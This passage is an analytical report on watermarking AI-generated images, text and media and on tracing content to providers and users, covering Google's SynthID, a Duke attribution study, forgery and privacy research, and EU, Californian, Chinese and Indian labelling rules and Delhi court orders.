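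Restricting access to the text detector is partly justified, because a weak result on a short passage is easy to misread and a teacher or employer might treat it as proof. But the restriction may also leave people accused on the basis of the watermark unable to test the claim themselves.

### Marking a finished picture

SynthID-Image instead adds the mark after another model has made the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes one neural network, the encoder, that makes small changes to the pixels and another, the decoder, that learns to recognise them. During training, the software alters the pictures as ordinary users might, for example by cropping, rotating or compressing them, so that the decoder learns to find the mark anyway. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

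Adding the mark after an image is generated lets Google use one system for all its image models. If each model built in its own mark, an investigator might need a different detector for every model and version. Google can also keep improving the decoder, but it cannot improve the marks on pictures that people have already downloaded, so any weaknesses in those marks remain.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to outside partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday alteration. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000, even after severe alterations. SynthID-O detected the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of each alteration varied at random, while the best competing system detected its own mark in 90.62%. At the most severe settings, the figures were 99.72% and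 83.37%. Google chose the tests, so its system may have had an advantage.

An error rate of one in 1,000 is low for an investigator with one picture, but a platform that ran that detector on a billion unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about a million. An operator can choose a stricter threshold but will then miss more marked pictures.

Google sets its thresholds using pictures it already knows to be marked or unmarked. Suppose 999 of them are unmarked, and a new picture scores higher than all 999. The paper's formula counts the new picture too, so the probability that an unmarked picture would score that high is at most 1 in 1,000. The software also compares the new picture with the known marked ones. If the picture plausibly belongs to both groups or to neither, the software can answer "uncertain" instead of guessing, which is much better for a person who might face an accusation.

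### The 136-bit payload

A SynthID-O mark can also carry a payload of 136 bits, enough for nearly 10⁴¹ different values. Gowal and colleagues discuss using payloads to distinguish between AI models and between the outside companies that share the system. A provider could in principle assign each user a different value.

Reading a payload is harder than detecting a mark, so a detector can identify a SynthID mark with near certainty without reliably recovering its payload. After everyday alterations, the decoder read an average of 99.59% of the bits correctly. If each bit failed independently, it would read all 136 correctly only about 57% of the time (0.9959¹³⁶). Errors probably cluster in the most badly damaged pictures, which would make the true figure higher. Engineers can also include spare bits to help correct errors.

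Researchers have removed watermarks from AI-generated content and forged them on content that the AI system never made. Forgery is more dangerous for innocent people because it falsely links the content to a company or, if the payload contains a user number, to a person.

Fingerprint matching offers some protection against forged marks. If Google has stored fingerprints of the pictures it generates, it can require a suspect picture to match one of them as well as carry the right payload. An unrelated photograph with a forged mark would then fail the fingerprint check.

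Gowal and colleagues at Google say fingerprinting produces more false matches as the database grows. If the database in the earlier hypothetical example grew from one billion pictures to ten billion, each search would return about 100 false matches instead of ten. The researchers conclude that a company needs rules on how long to keep fingerprints. Deleting old fingerprints limits false matches, but a victim who finds a fake after its fingerprint has been deleted will get no match.

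Storing text raises a further problem because, as Dathathri and colleagues note, a provider would have to keep every interaction to match text against its past output, including the interactions of people who have done nothing wrong. A watermark lets the provider recognise its model's output without such an archive.

### What the EU requires

The EU's marking duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. Companies can meet it by following the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. The European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance, but a company that does not sign must convince national authorities that its own method is adequate. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not among the prominent signatories the Commission names.

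Under the code, images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs need both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because the drafters concluded that no single technique was good enough. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. At that length, about 150 English words, the simplified example would give a z of roughly 2.4. The code acknowledges that text watermarks can be unreliable at this length and allows companies to restrict their text detectors to verified experts, as Anthropic has done.

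Three deadlines apply, as set out in Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026):

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The marking duty for newly released systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The same duty for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 February 2027 | The code's requirement that signatories' watermark detectors work together |

The February deadline could matter most to investigators. IPTC points out that a person with an unexplained picture currently has to try each company's detector in turn. Companies can solve this with a shared detector, a standard way to send a query to the right detector, or a publicly readable "signpost" in the content identifying which detector to use, or they can propose an equally effective alternative. Any of these could save days at the start of an investigation, when platforms may be about to delete their logs.

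Under the code, police and journalists must also have free and unlimited access to the detectors. On request, the company must supply the result as a signed file that includes the time and a hash of the content. This would help in court, because a defendant could check which file the detector examined. The company may not keep a copy of the content after the check, which matters to a victim who has to upload an intimate picture of herself.

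The code does much less to help find the user, because it keeps privacy-sensitive data out of metadata by default and makes fingerprinting and logging optional, though neither can replace the marks. A company that keeps such records must let users control what it logs and how long it retains the data, so a creator might be able to limit the record that would identify him.

In April, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked the drafters to limit personal data to what is strictly necessary or what the user chooses to include, and the final code has a very similar limit. The group also wanted an explicit right to remove personal information from provenance records. The code's rule on preserving metadata has no explicit exception for this, though EU data protection law still applies.

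### Personal data under California's act

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), as amended in 2025, also took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but text is exempt. Where feasible, the mark must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and "a unique identifier". A violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. In August 2026 the state senate was considering a bill to remove the million-user threshold, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

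The act divides the information in a mark into two kinds. System provenance data describes the tool or the content's authenticity and cannot reasonably lead to a particular user. Personal provenance data includes personal information and any unique device or service information that could reasonably be associated with a particular user. Each provider must offer a free public detector that shows the system data but never the personal data. The provider may not keep personal data from files people submit to the detector.

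These rules prevent a stalker from uploading a stranger's picture and learning who made it, but they also prevent a deepfake victim from identifying a creator this way. Both would see only that a certain company's tool made the picture at a certain time. To identify the creator, the victim would then have to go to the police or a court.

The unique identifier is harder to classify because the act does not specify what it must identify. If it is a serial number for the picture, and the provider's logs connect that number to an account, it could count as personal provenance data, which the public detector would have to hide. But the restrictions on personal data apply to the detector, and the act contains no general ban on putting such data in the mark. A provider could apparently embed a number that the public could not interpret but that its own staff could look up if they received a warrant.

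Starting in 2027, the act bars large platforms from stripping system provenance data and digital signatures, but not personal provenance data. A platform could therefore remove a photographer's name and keep the name of the AI tool, which is sensible for a source at risk but unhelpful to a photographer who wanted credit.

From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download must stop knowingly providing systems that do not add the required marks. This is one of the few rules aimed at open-weight models. It may reduce the number of unmarked tools that casual users find on large hosting sites, but it cannot remove the copies people already have. Dathathri and colleagues also observe that watermarking is difficult to enforce on models that anyone can run independently.

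### The company to ask

Suppose an anonymous website publishes an 800-word article accusing Vale of taking bribes. Police run it through several companies' detectors, and only Anthropic's finds a strong mark. They now know to send their demand to Anthropic and not to OpenAI or Google. They still do not know who wrote or posted the article, or whether Claude reworked a person's draft, and the mark does not show that the accusation is false.

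Anthropic could not read the user's name from the watermark, but it might have the conversation in its account records. With a warrant, police could ask for the account that received a distinctive passage from the article, as federal agents did with ChatGPT's answers in the Maine case. This would work only if Anthropic had kept the chat and could find it.

If the writer used another firm's app built on Claude, the police might have to send that firm a second demand. A second demand can also be needed for pictures when several companies share one watermarking system, unless the watermark's payload identifies the right customer.

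A negative result rules out very little, because the article could have come from an unmarked open-weight model, or from Claude and then been rewritten too much for the detector to recognise. Investigators would then have to start from the account that posted it. With a positive result, they would also have the name of a company to ask.

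## The Duke experiment: watermarks that name the user

If a watermark identifies only the company, police still depend on the company's account records. A provider could shorten the search by giving every user a different watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a similar practice in Hollywood, where studios mark each distributed copy of a film so that they can trace a leak to whoever received that copy. Marks in cinemas can even reveal which seat someone illegally recorded from.

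An AI provider may have 100 million users, far more than the number of copies a studio needs to tell apart. In *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024, since revised), Jiang, Guo and colleagues at Duke University examined whether watermarks could identify individual users of AI image generators at that scale.

### A string for every user

When a user signs up, the provider assigns the account a unique string of, say, 64 bits (ones and zeros) and stores it in a database. An encoder hides that string in every picture the user generates. If someone later finds a suspicious picture, a decoder reads 64 bits from it, and the provider compares them with every string in the database.

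The decoder makes mistakes, especially on compressed pictures, so the provider cannot insist on a perfect match. It uses bitwise accuracy, the share of bits that match between the decoded string and a user's string. The provider attributes the picture to the user with the highest bitwise accuracy, if that score reaches a detection threshold. If no user reaches the threshold, the provider treats the picture as coming from somewhere else. The Duke researchers mostly used a threshold of 0.9, which for a 64-bit string means at least 58 matching bits.

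Here is an invented example with ten bits, in which the decoder reads 1011001110:

| User | Stored string | Matching places | Bitwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1011001010 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0110101110 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Cleo | 0100110011 | 1 | 0.1 |

The picture goes to Ana, despite one misread bit.

Tolerating a few errors makes a large difference. If a decoder reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, it gets all 64 right in only about 53% of pictures, but at least 58 right in more than 99.99%. Gowal and colleagues at Google had criticised earlier research that seemed to encode a plain user number with no spare bits to allow for errors.

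Jiang and colleagues measure performance with three rates:

- The true detection rate is the share of a user's AI pictures that match at least one string in the database.
- The true attribution rate is the share that the system also assigns to the right user.
- The false detection rate is the share of pictures not made by AI that nevertheless match somebody.

The difference between the first two rates is the share of AI pictures that the system pins on the wrong user.

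### Keeping the strings apart

Suppose two users' strings agree in 56 of 64 places. If the decoder misreads five of the eight bits where they differ, the decoded string is closer to the innocent user's string than to the creator's. If the strings agree in only 47 places, the decoder would have to misread at least 11 of the 17 differing bits before the picture could reach the threshold for the innocent user. With an error rate of 1% per bit, that practically never happens by chance.

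The researchers turn this into a general rule. Let *a* be the largest share of places in which a user's string agrees with any other user's. If a picture's bitwise accuracy with its creator's string is above (1 + *a*) ÷ 2, that string is certain to be the closest match. For 47 matching places this bound is about 0.87, so any picture that reaches the 0.9 threshold for its creator is traced to the right person. For 56 places the bound is about 0.94, so the 0.9 threshold no longer guarantees a correct result.

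Finding the string that differs most from all existing ones is an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the problem grows. One exact algorithm took more than eight hours to choose 16 strings. The Duke program settles for a good string each time somebody registers:

1. It starts with a random string and finds the existing string most similar to it.
2. If the two agree in too many places, it flips a bit on which they agree and checks the whole database again.
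3. It tries different combinations of up to eight flips. If none works, it allows one more matching place and starts over.

This takes about 24 milliseconds per user. Among 100,000 strings chosen this way, the most similar pair matched in 47 places, compared with 56 for strings chosen at random.

### What the experiment found

Jiang and colleagues used images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E 2, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. They tested three existing watermarking systems, HiDDeN, StegaStamp and PRC, although they could run PRC only on Stable Diffusion. They simulated the 100,000 users, hid each user's string in 100 images and tried to trace those images back to the user.

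The system correctly attributed more than 94% of unaltered pictures for every user, and fewer than one user in 1,000 had a rate below 98%. With a million users, the average rate stayed close to 100%, but it was lower for the worst-served 1%.

Attribution also survived moderate JPEG compression. Accuracy began to fall sharply when the JPEG quality setting dropped below 40 out of 100, but the pictures themselves also deteriorated quickly at those settings. The researchers also tried noise, blur, and changes to brightness and contrast. They did not report testing cropping, which matters because people often crop screenshots.

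Longer strings would let users' watermarks differ in more bits, but HiDDeN could not read them as reliably. For the 1% of users whose watermarks it read least accurately, it got 97% of bits right with 48-bit strings and only 84% with 80-bit strings. An average of 84% is below the detection threshold, so the system would fail to trace many of those users' pictures.

Someone with access to the decoder can reduce attribution to zero while keeping the picture's quality, but someone who could only submit pictures to a detection service had to damage them badly to avoid attribution. A provider would therefore have to keep its decoder secret and would be wise to limit how often each person can use its detector.

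### How often an innocent user would match

The researchers checked 1,000 images not made by AI and found a false detection rate near zero. Even with no false matches, a test of that size could not rule out a true rate of about 0.3%, so a much smaller rate has to be estimated mathematically.

Suppose the decoder reads an ordinary photograph as 64 random bits. There are 2⁶⁴ possible strings, and 83,278,001 of them agree with a particular user's string in at least 58 places. The chance of a false match with that user is:

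p = 83,278,001 ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹²

This is about 4.5 in a trillion. For *s* users, the chance of matching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ˢ, or roughly *s* × p when the result is small.

Real decoders may read a certain bit as 1 more often than 0, whatever the picture. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by assuming that each bit has up to a 55% chance of matching a user's string. That raises p to about 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 137 times the original figure.

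| Number of users searched | Each bit matches 50% of the time | Each bit matches 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 in a trillion | 620 in a trillion |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 0.006% |
| 100 million | 0.045% | 6.0% |

The last figure agrees with the 6.00% in the researchers' table for 100 million users. It is a loose upper bound because it is calculated as if every bit leaned towards every user's string at once. But a bit that leans towards 1 makes a match more likely for users with a 1 in that place and less likely for users with a 0. If the provider chose the strings at random, these effects would cancel out on average, and the expected chance of a false match would return to about 0.045%. The rate measured in the experiments was also well below the theoretical bound.

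Although the average risk is low, a user whose string happened to match all the decoder's biases would face 137 times that risk for as long as she kept her account. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found a milder version of this problem in Stable Signature, which hides a 48-bit string in each image. They tested 1,000 random strings with a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked images. On average, less than 1% were flagged, but for about one string in ten the rate exceeded 1.5%.

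Adjusting the threshold for each string on a sample of everyday photographs, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, did not reliably help. On pictures of textures, 26% of strings still had rates above 1.5%. Watermarks that identify only the model have the same weakness. After the researchers calibrated a published version of Google's SynthID text detector to the same 1% target on ordinary web pages, it wrongly flagged about a third of unmarked computer code.

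Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold, which eliminated the unlucky strings in their image tests while still detecting at least 99.9% of marked pictures. Raising the Duke system's threshold from 58 matching bits to 60 would cut the 6% bound to about 0.07%. If the decoder read 99% of bits correctly, the system would still recognise about 99.95% of marked pictures, but it would miss more of the heavily compressed ones.

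### What a match would prove in court

The right figure to give a jury depends on how investigators found the suspect. If other evidence led them to one person and they compared the picture only with her string, the chance of a coincidental match would be 4.5 in a trillion, or somewhat higher if her string was more prone to chance matches. If the provider searched all 100 million users, an unmarked picture would match somebody about once in 2,200 searches, or about once in 17 at the upper bound. A prosecutor who quoted the 4.5-in-a-trillion figure after a search of the whole database would greatly overstate the evidence.

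Investigators can reduce this risk by searching fewer accounts. Jiang and colleagues suggest leaving out users whom the provider has verified as trustworthy. Searching only the accounts that were active when someone made the picture could narrow the list much further. If there were only 200 such accounts, the chance of a false match would be about one in eight million, even with the 55% assumption.

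A correct match still identifies an account, not the person using it. The Storm-2139 group allegedly made images with stolen credentials, so a match on those images would have identified one of Microsoft's customers.

Forgery is more worrying, because someone could put an innocent user's mark on an incriminating picture. Jiang and colleagues say forgery is easy with full access to the system, but that such access is unrealistic. They argue that without it, forging any valid mark is hard, and forging a particular user's mark is harder still because the forger does not know that user's string. They tried one published forgery method on 1,000 photographs against three recent watermarks, including PRC, and it never worked.

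Later research weakens this reply. *Reject and Report* (2026) describes other kinds of forgery that succeed against PRC. A forger may also have less need to know the string if the victim has published many marked pictures. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) calls it an open problem to resist a forger who has enough marked examples. People who openly share their AI art could therefore be the easiest to frame.

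An accused user's best defence might be provider logs showing that the account never generated the picture, but the provider might have deleted them by the time of the accusation. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a text watermark that can carry user identifiers, and advises against relying on detection as the only evidence in high-stakes cases. The same advice seems right for pictures.

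### The privacy of everybody else

A provider could store the watermark strings for 100 million users in about 800 megabytes, and would not need to keep any pictures. As long as it kept the list of accounts, it could identify an account years after deleting the user's chats. That would help a victim who discovers an old fake, but every other user's pictures would remain traceable too.

Jiang and colleagues accept that attribution trades off against privacy. They propose letting only trusted bodies, such as the provider or a designated authority, check the watermarks.

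Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, worry about what those trusted bodies might do. A company's logs stay with the company and cover only its own service, whereas a watermark stays in the content wherever it goes. An authority that obtained the detector and the list of users for one investigation could therefore keep tracing the same accounts afterwards.

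Their experiment also shows that a watermark can identify a user without carrying a payload. They used 12 watermarks that normally reveal only their presence, and gave each of up to 16 accounts its own secret key. Someone who held all the keys could assign at least 96% of outputs to the right account. This would not work for a large provider without much stricter thresholds, because the researchers allowed each key to match 1% of other accounts' outputs. At that rate, one output could match about a million of a provider's 100 million accounts.

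Outsiders without the keys could sometimes identify accounts too. Aremu and colleagues trained software on up to 4,000 outputs from each of 16 accounts, then tested whether it could match new outputs to the accounts that made them. It was right for 73% of texts and 91% of images, compared with about 6% for guessing. When all the accounts shared one key, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, so the software had been identifying accounts by their watermarks.

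Few people publish thousands of AI outputs under a known name, and the researchers tested only one text method and one image method this way. Still, a prolific user who later posted something anonymously might be at risk, and restricting access to the detector would not remove that risk. Aremu and colleagues suggest giving groups of users a shared key or changing keys regularly. They also suggest rules on who may trace users, for what purpose and for how long. Shared keys would protect users' privacy best, but they would stop the watermark from identifying an individual account.

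### Text, speech and video

User-level marks are harder to fit into text. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hid 36 bits in 200-token passages and recovered the whole string 91.7% of the time. Thirty-six bits allow about 69 billion values. If a provider assigned random values to 100 million users, most misread strings would match no user, but about one passage in 8,000 would be traced to the wrong user.

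Many defamatory posts are shorter than that. *XMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier methods become much less accurate on short texts, and proposes one that needs less text. According to *Look It Up* (2026), researchers have largely neglected texts below 200 tokens, such as product reviews and social media posts.

Watermarks in speech also have little room for data. According to *TriniMark* (2025), many attempts at user-level tracing can embed only tens of bits. In *GAMW* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues made a 16-bit watermark in synthetic speech considerably easier to read after distortion. But 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 users, too few for a large voice-cloning company.

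Video has more room for a watermark. *VIDSTAMP* (2025) describes a system that can recover a message from individual frames or segments, which could help when somebody posts only part of a clip. The computation needed to read the marks is an obstacle for large platforms, and *SIGMark* (2026) presents a way to reduce it.

The most relevant work for sexual deepfakes may be on image editing, because the creator often starts with a real photo of the victim. *TRACEMARK* (2026) describes a system that adds a user's mark to the uploaded photo before the AI edits it, then tries to read the mark from the edited image.

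No major AI company appears to have announced that it marks content with a user's identity, and Anthropic says Claude's text watermark cannot be traced to a person. Outsiders cannot easily check such claims. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that the published method behind these text watermarks embeds no information about the user, but that nobody outside a company can see how the company assigns its keys. A company that quietly gave each account its own key could trace users without encoding any user information in the watermark.

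## China and India: laws that tie synthetic content to an identified user

Chinese law relies on providers checking who their users are and keeping a record of what they made, so a provider doesn't need to hide a user's number in a picture. AI-made files carry a reference number in their metadata, and the companies that generate and publish them must know their users' real identities. India has required an identifier in synthetic files since February 2026, but its new rules do not require companies to check users' names.

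### China's hidden label

China built its system in two stages, starting with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* traces today's two kinds of label to the Provisions: visible ones that warn viewers and hidden ones that viewers do not notice. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or an identity card number, and bars unverified users from publishing through the service. Chinese phone companies must check their customers' identity documents, so a phone number normally leads to a name. Article 16 requires the hidden labels and, as Conventus Law explains, makes providers keep logs.

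The second stage began on 1 September 2025 and specified what the hidden label contains. The rules, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require providers to record in the file's metadata the kind of content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the item. Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, among the four agencies that issued the Measures.

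None of these fields contains the user's name. Files made under the EU's code of practice also leave out personal data by default. But a Chinese provider should have the user's verified identity in its records, while a European one may have only a throwaway email address.

Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find it. If the label is missing but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform must tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the platform must tell viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata.

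### From a file to a person

Suppose a video of rats in a restaurant kitchen spreads in Chengdu, and the owner tells the police that it is fake. The police download the video from a platform and read its hidden label. The label entries in this example are hypothetical.

| Field | Entry | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Type of content | AI-generated | Supports the owner's account |
| Provider | Code for Inkwell, a video generator | The company that made the video |
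| Provider's reference number | 48213307 | Inkwell's record of that output |
| Platform | Code for a video-sharing app | The company that published it |
| Platform's reference number | 9920175 | The post, and the account behind it |

Chinese regulators published encoding rules for providers alongside a mandatory national standard, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. The police can use these rules to work out which company the code belongs to. They then ask Inkwell which account generated item 48213307 and whose phone number or identity card the account holder used to register. The platform can tell them who posted the video. With the label, the police can therefore trace the creator and the poster separately, without the phone searches needed in the earlier example of the two schoolboys.

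The Measures do not specify how to trace a reference number to an account, which is possible only if the provider's logs connect the two. They set a minimum period for keeping logs in one situation, when a user asks for a file without the visible label. The provider may agree after explaining the user's own duty to label the file, but must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This rule covers the outputs most likely to deceive people. A victim who discovers the fake after six months may find that the logs needed to trace its reference number have been deleted.

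Screenshots and screen recordings also lose the metadata. A watermark might survive them, but the Measures only encourage providers to add one. If the platform still recognises the copy as synthetic, the new label it adds can be traced to whoever posted the copy, but not to the generator.

Reposting causes a similar problem. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises an official's explanation that hidden labels keep information about only the most recent platform, to limit costs. If somebody downloads the rat video from one app and uploads it to another, the label no longer points to the first post. The police would have to question the second poster or rely on the provider's number.

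A creator can avoid the provider's records by using a foreign service or running an open-weight model at home. Investigators then have to start from the posting account, as they would in other countries, but a verified account is much more useful to them than one opened with a false name and a new email address. The verified person may still not be the creator, because a teenager's phone contract may be in a parent's name and fraudsters can buy or steal accounts.

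Someone could also copy another user's label into a file to frame that user. The Measures forbid faking labels or maliciously deleting them, but a ban does not help investigators spot a fake. The national standard offers some technical help. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it explains how to record information about a label's integrity and the content's consistency. Inkwell could also compare the suspect video with its own record of item 48213307.

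The official quoted by Geopolitechs says that major platforms complied quickly and that labelling expanded rapidly, but this is a regulator's assessment of its own policy. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that labelling helps the police find creators of harmful content, because many of the labelled videos could be harmless.

### What India's identifier identifies

India's amendments took effect on 20 February 2026 and cover synthetic audio and visual content. They apply to "intermediaries", companies that carry or host other people's content, such as social platforms. Where technically feasible, these companies must embed permanent metadata or another provenance mark with a unique identifier. Large platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer, according to Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*.

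Bar & Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* says the identifier points to the computer resource that generated or modified the content. The human rights group WITNESS quotes the rule as pointing to "the computer resource of the intermediary". Its *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) objects that this records which platform handled a file but not how the file was made. WITNESS also expects the duty to fall in practice on platforms rather than on the companies that build AI models.

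If that is right, the identifier could help little in the hardest cases. Suppose a man makes a fake nude with a foreign app that doesn't comply with Indian law, then posts it on a large platform. If the platform adds the only identifier, investigators learn where he posted the picture, which they probably knew already. To find him, they still need the platform's subscriber records, which may contain a false name. If he used a compliant AI tool, investigators should at least be able to learn from the identifier which other company to ask.

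The rules also let each company choose its own identifier format, and WITNESS points out that they do not require a cryptographic signature. Investigators may therefore be unable to read some companies' identifiers or tell whether someone has altered them.

### When a victim can learn the name

WITNESS reads one clause of the amendments as allowing a platform to disclose the identity of a user who broke the rules on synthetic content to a person claiming to be the victim or the victim's representative. The user would have no right to prior notice or to contest the identification, and the complainant would face no clear standard of proof.

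Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* describes the clause differently, as part of companies' duty to warn users that making or sharing unlawful synthetic content may lead to disclosure of their identity. On this reading, the clause creates no new power, and a victim needs some other legal basis to get the user's name.

It seems better to read the clause as a warning, because it allows disclosure only "in accordance with applicable law", which refers to rules elsewhere. But a cautious platform might still adopt the broader reading. The same amendments give it only three hours to act on a takedown order, or two for intimate images, and it risks losing its legal protection if it knowingly fails to act, so it may hand over a name rather than argue about whether it should.

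### The Delhi orders

Indian plaintiffs were asking courts for the names of online users before the amendments. In a case before the Delhi High Court (2024), a woman whom social media users had accused over one of her posts sought the subscriber information of seven defendants. Since then, film stars and other celebrities have made many such requests to the court in suits over personality rights, meaning control over the use of their name, face and voice.

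The Indian equivalent of John Doe is "Ashok Kumar". In *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (Delhi High Court, November 2026), seven of the other defendants are Facebook or Instagram accounts, listed by username at the address of Meta's Indian office. In a 2025 suit, the same court described how plaintiffs usually sue unknown people first and then get subscriber information from the platforms.

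Some orders do require disclosure. In December 2025 a judge gave Meta and Google three weeks to supply subscriber information and sign-in IP addresses, according to *Delhi High Court Protects Personality Rights of Andhra Pradesh Deputy Chief Minister*. The suit was brought by Pawan Kalyan, a film star and the state's deputy chief minister. In April 2026 another judge told the same companies to disclose details of accounts that had misused the actor Arjun Kapoor's identity. That order also covered the removal of deepfakes and obscene AI content, according to Telangana Today's *Delhi HC protects actor Arjun Kapoor's personality rights* (2026).

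The October 2026 order for the actor Vijay Deverakonda seems to focus on removal. *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of actor Vijay Deverakonda* (Srivastava, 2026) reports that Justice Vikas Mahajan told Meta, Google and X to take down content the actor had identified. Shopping sites had 72 hours to remove unauthorised merchandise, and domain registrars had 72 hours to suspend the impostors' websites. The government was to have internet providers block those sites. Srivastava mentions no direction to reveal who ran the accounts, though the full order could contain one, since news reports often leave out minor directions. Removal alone would leave the creators anonymous and free to open new accounts.

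Mahajan also declined, for now, to stop others from using the word "Rowdy", which Deverakonda associates with one of his roles. This is consistent with Hindustan Times' *From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (2026), published the same month, which describes the court as taking a narrower approach to celebrities' rights.

Even a successful request may identify someone other than the creator of a fake. The actor Mohanlal's complaint, summarised in the Delhi High Court's *Mohanlal Viswanathan Nair versus John Doe/Ashok Kumar and Ors* (2026), covers a YouTube channel that posted an AI-generated tutorial on cloning his voice from an interview. Google's records might identify whoever posted the tutorial, but not the viewers who followed it.

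These suits can also affect harmless accounts. Kalyan's case included Instagram accounts run by fans, who had a week to make clear that they were fan accounts before Meta was to deactivate them. Kalyan's position as a serving politician is also a concern, because an American judge would normally want evidence of a wrong before naming a politician's anonymous critic. A politician with a weak claim about criticism could try to avoid that requirement by claiming misuse of their face instead.

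### Deterrence and access to justice

The first argument for identifying users by default is deterrence. People may hesitate to make a fake if they know the police can look up its reference number. Steve Kramer's case gives this some support, since he apparently thought nobody could trace the Biden robocall.

The Radnor case suggests otherwise, because the boy apparently left a payment record and used a school-issued device. Teenagers who already leave such obvious traces may not be deterred by one more. Professional fraudsters would probably notice a registration rule, but they are also best able to switch to an open-weight model. Deterrence should work best on cautious adults who lack technical skill, but neither China's compliance claims nor the Delhi orders show how many of them there are.

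Supporters can make a stronger argument about victims' access to justice. A legal right does little for a woman who spends months getting a platform's records and finds a false name in them. Verified registration would make the name in those records much more reliable. But the Chinese labelling rules give her no right to obtain the records herself, so she depends on the police taking up her case. In India she can go to court, but most of the plaintiffs who have succeeded there are famous, such as Mohanlal, who had six lawyers at one hearing.

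Direct disclosure by platforms, which is how WITNESS reads the Indian clause, would help people who cannot afford that. It would also help a stalker who claims to be the victim in a picture, or an employer who says a worker's satirical video is a malicious deepfake, because claims get less checking when the procedure is cheaper.

Registration also affects far more innocent people than creators of harmful content. China had about 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of them made something unlawful, companies would hold the verified identities of 9,999 innocent people for every offender.

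### Whistleblowers and people who never used AI

Critics worry most about journalists, dissidents and their sources. In an attempted murder case unrelated to AI, police in Hyderabad, India, asked X for a user's phone number, email address, devices and IP logs. Bar & Bench's *User not named in FIR cited by police* (2026) reports that the Telangana High Court cancelled the demand the next day, in August 2026, because the initial police report did not mention the user.

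The court acted quickly, but only because a man who knew about the demand challenged it under his own name. The Indian clause does not require notice, and that is therefore a serious flaw, whichever reading of the clause is correct.

WITNESS also warned in 2026 that marking rules could expose people who never used AI. Techdirt quotes the group's scenario of a documentary filmmaker whose editing software asks for her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the program adds her account details to the Content Credentials of every file she exports. When she anonymously sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, the file contains her name.

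In another scenario, a human rights group removes the names of its staff from footage of a war zone but leaves the signature of the program it used. Other videos that the group publishes under its own name carry the same signature. If 30 organisations worked in the area and only two used that program, anyone who compared the files could narrow the search to those two.

Both scenarios are fictional, and the filmmaker's problem comes from a poor default setting, which a software company could change without weakening any rule on AI content. But the danger could grow if governments required such credentials for publishing. Techdirt quotes WITNESS's observation that a state could require journalists to register their identities for this purpose without changing the technical standard.

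India's amendments are narrower than that because they exclude good-faith editing, transcription and translation that does not create a misleading record, so the filmmaker's genuine clip should need no mark. WITNESS gives the example of a journalist whose work is permanently tied to a platform's identifier because she used AI translation, but Bar & Bench lists translation among the exclusions. A film that gives a witness a synthetic face to protect her would probably still need the mark.

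China's rules could more easily affect people who used no AI. A platform that wrongly suspects a genuine video of being synthetic must add its own code and reference number to the file. If a factory worker uploads real footage of a chemical spill and the platform mistakes compression artefacts for signs of AI, everyone who downloads the video gets a number that leads back to the post and, through the platform's records, to the worker's verified identity. Platforms do not have to run detectors, which should make this less common.

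The two countries also differ on whether someone may remove a mark to protect a source. China forbids "malicious" removal, which might allow an editor to remove a mark for a good reason, though the authorities would decide what counts as malicious. India's rules have no such qualification, and WITNESS says they leave no lawful way to redact metadata that turns out to identify someone.

The group wants India to require court approval before a platform identifies a user to a complainant, and to make the platform notify the user first. Notice would give a guilty user time to wipe a phone, but the platform could preserve its records before sending the notice. The court hearing would take time and cost victims money. The delay would be easier to accept if India kept its two-hour deadline for removing intimate images, since the image could come down while a judge considered whether to release the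 user's name.

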